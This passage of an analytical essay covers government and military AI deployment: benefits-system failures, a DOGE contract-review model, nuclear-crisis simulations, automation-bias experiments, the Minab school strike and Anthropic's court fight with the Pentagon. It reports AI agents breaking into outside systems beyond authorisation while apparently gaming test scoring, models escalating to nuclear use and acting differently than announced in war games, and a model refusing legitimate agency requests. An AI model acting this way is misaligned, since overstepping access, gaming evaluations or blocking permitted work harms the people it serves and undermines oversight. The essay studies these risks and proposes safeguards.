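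Sandra Palmen, one of the agency's lawyers, warned in March 2017 that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. The national ombudsman criticised the agency that August. It carried on until journalists, two persistent members of parliament and the court's change of position forced it to stop. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model has no reliable error rate, partly because investigators had found many of the victims without using it.

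Only the contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a large language model like those in GenAI.mil. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, began writing a program on his second day at the veterans' department. It used a commercial model to classify each contract by whether it was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.

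ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often contain little except standard terms. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Nobody has published a full error rate. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes had been made and that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

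The department replied that its staff had checked the list. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on it, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. ProPublica did not show that any patient was harmed, or that the model's answer caused each cancellation. Staff limited the damage by keeping contracts that the model had marked, and DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May after he spoke to a reporter, but no court or auditor stopped the review.

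This is the clearest case of haste among the four. Comparing 50 of the model's contract values with the department's own records would have taken an afternoon and exposed the $34 million error. Less harm is known from it than from the others, probably because the program only made suggestions and people still made the decisions, whereas in Michigan the software issued the accusation itself.

The 30-day deadline at the veterans' department resembles Hegseth's. In the other three cases, the pressure was about money or toughness and lasted for years, so it did more to keep a bad system running than to make it launch early. Australian officials had a budget forecast to protect, and the Dutch anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its costs. People outside the agencies ended all three schemes. The claimants who were harmed had no say over the software, as when h is small in the race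 model.

### Slow buyers and careful commanders

People who have worked in military procurement may doubt that governments deploy too early, because the usual complaint is that systems arrive too late. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. He found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer, but he ranks its contract law and purchasing rules among the biggest obstacles to their working with it. According to Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael thinks the department has long used too little AI. If a department normally fields software three years late, an order to hurry may bring deployment closer to the right date.

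This is a good reason to speed up purchasing, and much of that can be done without reducing testing. Security approvals are slow partly because offices repeat each other's work, and Hegseth's strategy directs them to accept approvals granted elsewhere. Bowne recommends flexible contracts that let a company revise its product as it learns from users, which could reveal faults sooner than a fixed specification would. Speeding up purchasing becomes a problem when one board is responsible for removing both paperwork and tests, and is rewarded for both based on the same monthly figures.

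Commanders also want tools that work, and an officer will immediately stop using a drone that turns back towards its own launch crew. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

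But self-interest guards only against errors that the user notices and suffers from. If a targeting tool mistakes a family's truck for a rocket launcher, the officer may see an explosion on the screen and count the strike as a success. Michigan's officials were in a similar position with MiDAS, since false and true accusations looked alike in the agency's accounts and both brought in money. Commanders' self-interest therefore protects their own troops better than it protects foreign civilians or people on a watch list.

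### Whether there is a race

Hegseth's argument, like the race model, assumes a contest in which being first matters a great deal. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, disputes part of this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He points out that scholars define an arms race as rapid, competitive growth in military spending or forces, and that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile, so a country doesn't win by acquiring it on a particular day.

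Spending has grown a lot since 2021, which weakens Scharre's first point more than his second. And he doesn't think governments can relax. He worries that each will cut its testing because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the others are cutting theirs. Teams in the race model also choose their safety level based on what they expect their rivals to do.

American officials don't describe the contest consistently. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". In the same appearance he said that the US technology industry "is ahead. It's going to stay ahead", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. If he is right about the lead, the race model implies that the United States has room to be more careful, since a leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. Stanley was defending the pace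 at which companies build models, and a month spent testing one before it enters a targeting system would not slow its developer. This is true even if, as he could answer, the lead exists only because the industry never slowed down.

### Studying only the failures

Robodebt, MiDAS, the Dutch benefits affair and the veterans' contracts are well known because they went wrong. Suppose nine in ten government software projects face a tight deadline or a savings target, and these pressures have no effect on quality. Inquiries would still find that about nine in ten failed projects had been under pressure. To show that pressure causes failure, a researcher would also have to count the projects that succeeded under pressure and those that failed without it.

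No count exists of how many hurried government AI projects worked and how many failed. Official inquiries such as royal commissions rarely examine successful tools, and OMB's inventory of civilian AI uses was not designed to record which projects were under political pressure. GenAI.mil may be a hurried project that worked, at least for paperwork, but the Pentagon has published little about the tool's errors.

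The inquiries provide better evidence than a correlation because they can trace a single warning through an organisation. The royal commission had the lawyers' advice from 2014 and the later proposal that left it out, and could question the officials who had handled both. This is strong evidence that the wish for savings helped override a known objection in that department, but it shows little about how often this happens elsewhere.

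Michigan also provides a rough comparison within one agency, under the same budget and managers. The state reviewed 22,589 MiDAS-era fraud findings in which a person had taken some part and reversed 44 percent of them, compared with 93 percent of those the computer had decided alone. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that removing staff made errors much more common. A 44 percent reversal rate is still terrible, and the staff who remained, working under the same pressure, seem to have approved a great many wrong findings.

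## Whether current models are reliable enough for critical uses

Deploying a system early does little harm if it already works well. Frontier models can't be judged reliable or unreliable in general, because the same model may be excellent at summarising a travel policy and poor at judging whether a building is still a barracks. The error rate a buyer can accept also depends on the use. If staff and software had misidentified 1 percent of the about 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong target. A short trial could easily miss such a fault, since a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 100 test cases.

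The published figures on Maven cover the numbers of users and targets but not errors, so outsiders have to judge reliability from simulations, experiments on people who check AI output, and accounts of what went wrong in use.

### Nuclear crises in simulation

Researchers can't test models in a real nuclear crisis, so they invent crises and have models play the leaders. Rivera et al. (2024) did this with several language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer game in which the models also wrote out their reasoning on every turn.

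Three models took part: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

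In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, a large-scale nuclear strike on the rival country. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing badly.

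| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, so a single result moves these percentages by about seven points. The accidents were designed to imitate miscommunication and technical failure. The software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a very high step, but not the highest.

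GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it rarely went beyond posturing with its nuclear forces, and it lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it typically escalated beyond threatening a strategic attack, and it won three quarters of them. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the two sets of games used different scenarios. Still, a tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have reported that GPT-5.2 was restrained, perhaps too restrained. Real military crises usually come with deadlines, so tests for this kind of use should vary the time pressure, as Payne recommends.

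There are good reasons to doubt that these percentages predict the advice a commander would get. The game's rules favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that was behind on the last turn had almost nothing to lose by escalating, so escalation that looks reckless may have been competent play.

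The models were also playing characters. The brief for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the differences between the models are real. But this doesn't show how any of them would answer a colonel who asked for four options and the risks of each. In a real headquarters, people would also read the answer before anyone acted on it.

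Payne's evidence of deception also needs careful reading, because it concerns what Claude told the enemy. At the higher levels of escalation, Claude usually did more than it had announced, but bluffing an enemy is part of the contest and is not evidence that a model would mislead the officer it works for.

Payne's game had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. He cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. He says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their behaviour a good deal with the wording of the scenario. The models in that comparison are now old, and newer versions have also replaced the three Payne tested.

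I don't think a buyer should conclude from 21 games that a model will recommend nuclear strikes. But buyers can no longer assume that commercial models lean towards caution because their developers train them to be polite and harmless. The models' wording also gives little warning. When GPT-5.2 proposed several tactical nuclear strikes in one game, it called them "a controlled but decisive matching move", which a tired officer could easily mistake for sober staff work.

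### What a human check adds

Two opposite biases can undermine the usual safeguard against unreliable models, which is to have a person make the final decision. Reviewers may tend to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy deserves (automation bias) or to reject it when they should follow it (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz also presented the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that year.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which the experimenters said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters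 randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. Participants also followed a human more readily than an algorithm when both were well tested, but preferred the algorithm when it was half-tested and the human was half-trained. That preference matters in a department that wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release.

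These percentages include every change of answer, though, even those from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 planes out of five correctly, barely better than chance. Taking advice may be sensible for someone that unsure.

In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. They counted changes to a wrong answer separately from changes to a right one. In the easier rounds where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent.

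Both figures look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the civilians. So testing a tool and telling operators how well it did may well help them.

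The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, participants rejected a correct recommendation in about 45 percent of all trials. Because the AI was right in only some of the trials, they rejected an even larger share of its correct recommendations.

This is somewhat encouraging for the Pentagon. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely reason for the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, more of them studied science or engineering, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also students with nothing at stake, and no one has yet repeated the experiment with working targeting officers.

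The task differs from targeting in two ways that probably make human checking look more effective than it would be in targeting. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, and people tend to stick to what they have already said. An officer using Maven sees the software's proposal first. Participants could also check the advice by looking at the picture again, because Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds in which a key feature was hidden. An officer who wants to know whether a building is still a barracks may have to find newer imagery, search another database or call an analyst.

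The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Its design could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Errors of omission may be the more dangerous kind when staff come to assume that no alarm means all is well.

Speed makes each of these problems worse. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take at least 500 hours, or about 21 people working the full 24 hours, while one person could spend a minute on each in about 17 hours. In a minute, an officer can confirm that the target marker is on the right building, but can't find out who has moved in since the last survey.

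A human check helps only if the reviewer uses information the software didn't. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 20 of 1,000 sites as military because their database entries are old. A reviewer with fresh imagery might catch 16 of them, but one who consults the same database will catch none, however careful. Better software doesn't solve this by itself, because an officer who has seen 99 good recommendations has little reason to spend half an hour checking the next one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

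Commanders can also cause over-reliance through orders, such as a standing procedure that tells staff to accept any recommendation above a certain confidence score. Staff who follow it aren't showing psychological bias, so retraining them wouldn't fix the problem. Kahn and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

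### Agents that act outside their instructions

The models in these experiments could only make recommendations or pick from a list. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and may run programs or log in to other systems. In 2026, developers' own agents reached real outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

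The break-ins happened during security tests, in which developers ask models to attack something, so they don't show how often an agent that processes travel claims would misbehave. But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR, a research group that investigated that incident, concluded that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. If the companies that built the agents could not confine them to a test, a government department should not expect written instructions to stop an agent from going beyond its assigned work.

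Keeping the Pentagon's classified networks separate from the internet should prevent an agent from reaching an outside company, but it doesn't keep the agent away from other systems on the same network, where it may find intelligence files or other people's accounts. A security approval based on whether outsiders can get in doesn't address this risk either, because the agent is already inside the network.

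Agencies can limit the damage by restricting an agent's permissions. An agent that summarises supply reports needs only to read one set of folders and write to one other. It should have its own login, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of the officer it works for. Somebody on duty should be able to shut it off. These are ordinary precautions against a careless or dishonest employee, and they work whether or not anyone understands why the agent strayed from its task.

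### AI in the Iran war and the Minab school

The most serious evidence from operations comes from the first day of the war with Iran. By then the armed forces were using Maven heavily. Kahn and colleagues cite Bloomberg's reporting that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes, when this used to take hours or days. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said the AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

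On 28 February 2026, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

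Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. They said the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also recounts. The order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for checking targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who work on protecting civilians.

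The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance. The West Point experiment could not test for this kind of error.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed while its users expect more of it than the designers intended. After the strike became known, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. This suggests that the earlier version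 did these checks poorly or not at all, and that they were at least partly feasible, so a buyer could have asked for them before the war.

No published inquiry attributes the strike to AI. The Pentagon has not released its report. In mid-October an official said the investigation was continuing, though others told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the midterm elections. CNN had earlier reported that a separate review of the intelligence was delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Even by the officials' account, AI was one cause among several, and the fault lay in how people relied on it. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school.

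A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. The US government rejects that conclusion. It concerns legal responsibility, and neither Hindustan Times nor Outlook India reports any finding by the mission about AI.

The many newspaper accounts of the Pentagon's investigation mostly repeat Bloomberg's, so they add less support than independent reports would. The officials who spoke may also have had reason to blame the software, the database or the White House rather than their own colleagues. I find their story plausible because it is detailed and fits the satellite images, but the full report could change it.

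Even if every detail is right, Minab is weak evidence about frontier models. A language model is only one part of Maven, and no public account identifies which part handled this site. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether Claude was involved. The strike is much better evidence about human review. People approved the target, as the Pentagon's defenders emphasise, but they did not catch an error that was visible in satellite images.

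### The comparison with people

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it, so it should be compared with human performance, not perfection. In one of many examples, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. The US government said that planners had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases that should have exposed the mistake had the wrong address for the embassy. China never accepted this explanation. If it is true, an old database entry contributed to the bombing of a protected building 27 years before Minab, when no modern AI was involved.

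People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite happened in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to units that were used to leaving the system on its automatic settings.

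The reply is right in principle. If officers with AI hit fewer schools than officers without it, refusing the tool would lead to more deaths, and Minab alone cannot show that they don't hit fewer. But people who say AI makes targeting more precise also need a measured human error rate, which can't be worked out from a few famous disasters.

The comparison should also account for how much the tool is used. Suppose a staff working by hand picks 100 targets a day and gets 2 percent wrong, which means two wrong strikes a day. With AI, the same staff picks 1,000 a day and gets 1 percent wrong, which means ten wrong strikes a day, five times as many despite half the error rate. Hitting more targets early might still shorten the war and save lives overall, but that is a claim about strategy that can't be judged from the tool's accuracy.

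An experiment could measure the error rates at fairly low cost, because the Pentagon has thousands of old target files for sites whose true use is now known. Testers could mix barracks and launchers with schools, clinics, decoys and places that had changed hands, and assign the files at random to working targeting teams. Some teams would use Maven, some would work without it, and a third group would use it at the pace of the first day in Iran, to show how much of the problem comes from the software and how much from haste. The testers would record civilian sites marked as targets, real targets missed, the time spent, and how often a reviewer corrected the software. Each group would need about 2,300 files to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent.

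A replay like this cannot reproduce fear or an enemy who is trying to deceive the system, so the Pentagon would also need records from real operations. The record for each strike would have to show whether software proposed the target, which version was running, how old the imagery was, how long the review took and whether anyone changed the proposal. Investigators would then have to examine a random sample of strikes, with and without AI, for civilian harm, because checking only those that make the news would miss errors in places journalists cannot reach.

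The same method would work for a benefits agency, which could give old claims to caseworkers with and without the model and compare their decisions with the correct ones. It would be harder to apply to advice in a nuclear crisis, because there is no set of past crises for which the right answers are known.

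## Whether a developer's limits can hold against a government

A developer that doesn't trust its model with a task can ban that use in the contract, and a government that dislikes the ban can buy another product. The Pentagon could have just replaced Anthropic's product in February 2026, but Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reached different results on whether the law allowed this.

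### From the contract to the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, at first through Palantir, as Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco recounted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its own two-year agreement. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It let them analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but kept the two bans that Anthropic later refused to drop.

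The talks about GenAI.mil turned into a three-month exchange of emails and draft clauses between Amodei and Michael. The Maduro raid took place in January, partway through that exchange. Michael later cited the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's part in the raid as one of his reasons for the designation, although he identified nothing the company had done to stop the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an account of the meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about the model being insecure. But he would not accept a supplier with a veto, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would either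 designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The ban and the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

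Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury dropped Claude, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile ordered Anthropic to stop work. The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic as a risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

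### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that enemies would plant faults in military computer systems. The newer one, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It sued in San Francisco on 9 March over section 3252 and the announcements of 27 February, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the notice under section 4713.

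| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the power covers | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy, including cloud services |
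| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the secretary may postpone in an urgent case |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld (25 September 2026) |

Under either statute, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that he must also explain to Congress what the risk is.

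The difference in wording matters most for a supplier that is open about its limits. Suppose a developer trains its next model to refuse to choose targets without human approval, and says so in the manual. Calling that developer an adversary subverting a system would be odd. But the developer is plainly a person, and it has changed what the product will do, so it is much harder to say whether it has "manipulated" the product.

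On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges reasoned in their *Order* (2026) that a suspension would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness". MeriTalk reported that, after the ruling, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while the lawsuits continued.

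### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August and upheld nearly all of Anthropic's claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way even if the company had kept quiet.

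The government's lawyers said that negotiating a contract isn't protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the state should use AI, which is a matter of public concern even if a contract prompted his argument.

She had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had announced the ban in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in his memo that the risk increased as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March.

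The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused privately. This was its best argument, because Michael's memo also blamed the contract terms, and Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Lin pointed out that the two limits had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and no one had treated them as a security risk. Hegseth had raised the threat only after the disagreement reached the newspapers. The government also maintained that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

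Nobody can know what Hegseth would have done about a silent refusal. The law put the burden of proof on the government, so this uncertainty counted against it.

Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the ban would fail even under that looser test, because it went far beyond any plausible security purpose. Fear of tampering with a weapons system doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to give up Claude. At the hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

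Lin also found that Hegseth should have shown Anthropic the case against it beforehand. A single letter from Anthropic could have corrected Michael's claim about disabling Claude during a battle. In court, the government stopped defending that claim.

She concluded that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees also lacked the required discussion of milder measures. An obvious one was to accept Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another product.

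### Judge Katsas and the word "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined him. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that both had pressed Anthropic's lawyer in May on whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

Anthropic argued that the 2018 act requires malice, which Hegseth had not found. Katsas held that the supplier's motive is irrelevant. On this reading, a tool that fails during an operation puts soldiers in the same danger whether its maker is a foreign spy or a conscientious company.

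According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority was satisfied by evidence that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply an altered version, and that the model had refused some government requests. Katsas considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution.

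Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the word "manipulate", which she read too narrowly to cover what Anthropic had done.

Each side has a good textual argument. The strongest evidence for Katsas is the change in wording between 2010 and 2018, because a reader should assume that a legislature changes its words for a reason. Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it had written "subvert". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

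The position of "manipulate" supports the narrower reading, because the word follows "or otherwise" at the end of a list of hostile acts. Lawyers usually read a general word in that position as covering more acts of the same kind. If "manipulate" meant any change to how a product works, every software company would be manipulating its products whenever it fixed a bug. Congress is unlikely to have meant to let the Pentagon blacklist a company for that.

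The Pentagon's use of the urgency clause is also open to doubt. Hegseth skipped the usual notice on the grounds that the danger was immediate, and the court accepted this (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Yet the Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it in the war with Iran. The government could answer that an army at war needs time to remove a tool but can stop buying more of it at once. Even so, a 30-day exchange of letters would have fitted within those 180 days.

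### Why the two courts differed

The statutes account for much of the difference, because Lin could not have found Anthropic to be an "adversary" without stretching the word's meaning. Besides the designation, she also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, and their breadth made it easier to infer that the purpose was punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Pentagon would buy.

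The judges also drew different conclusions from similar technical facts. By September nobody was claiming that Anthropic could reach into an installed copy of Claude, but there was still a worry that the company might hide something in the next version. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's tests of each model before installation and to the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic could influence the product at all.

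The majority's worry has some basis, because tests can miss rare faults. But it applies equally to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon, so it supports testing all of their models more rigorously and does little to explain why only one company was designated a risk.

The two courts do conflict on free speech. The same officials made the designations in the same week over the same dispute. The D.C. Circuit's judges wrote in April that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth was acting like a dissatisfied customer if the cause was the company's refusal of a contract term, but he was punishing a critic if it was the publicity, as Lin found. Michael's memo gives both reasons, so the outcome can depend on who the judge thinks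 must prove what.

### Whether the limits had obstructed anyone

Michael made his case again on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Pentagon "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account of the older terms may be fair, but it does not explain why the talks failed, because by then only the two limits were in dispute.

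The government's clearest example of an interrupted task is that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved them. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless counted past refusals against the company. The court had some reason to, because the episode shows that a developer's training can block legitimate work that nobody meant to block.

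Michael's other evidence, the question about the Maduro raid and the disputed offer of exceptions by phone, concerned what Anthropic might do in future.

Anthropic's evidence was about its record so far. Its head of public-sector sales said that, apart from the dispute over terms, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The Pentagon began auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental changes, and the government did not claim in court that the auditors had found any.

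The evidence favours Anthropic's position that its two limits had not obstructed military work before 2026, since the government produced no mission that either limit had stopped. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon said it had no interest in the two prohibited uses and so may never have requested them. The limits would matter only if the Pentagon changed its mind, in which case they are designed to obstruct it.

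### Declining a product and banning it elsewhere

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. They disagreed about how far its choice may bind other companies, such as a hypothetical firm that makes radar for the air force and for civilian airports, and whose engineers and accountants all use Claude.

The Pentagon can refuse to have Claude in the air force's radar, which is its own equipment. Both statutes let it exclude a supplier from subcontracts for equipment the statutes cover. A ban limited to the radar itself would do little more than an ordinary contract term.

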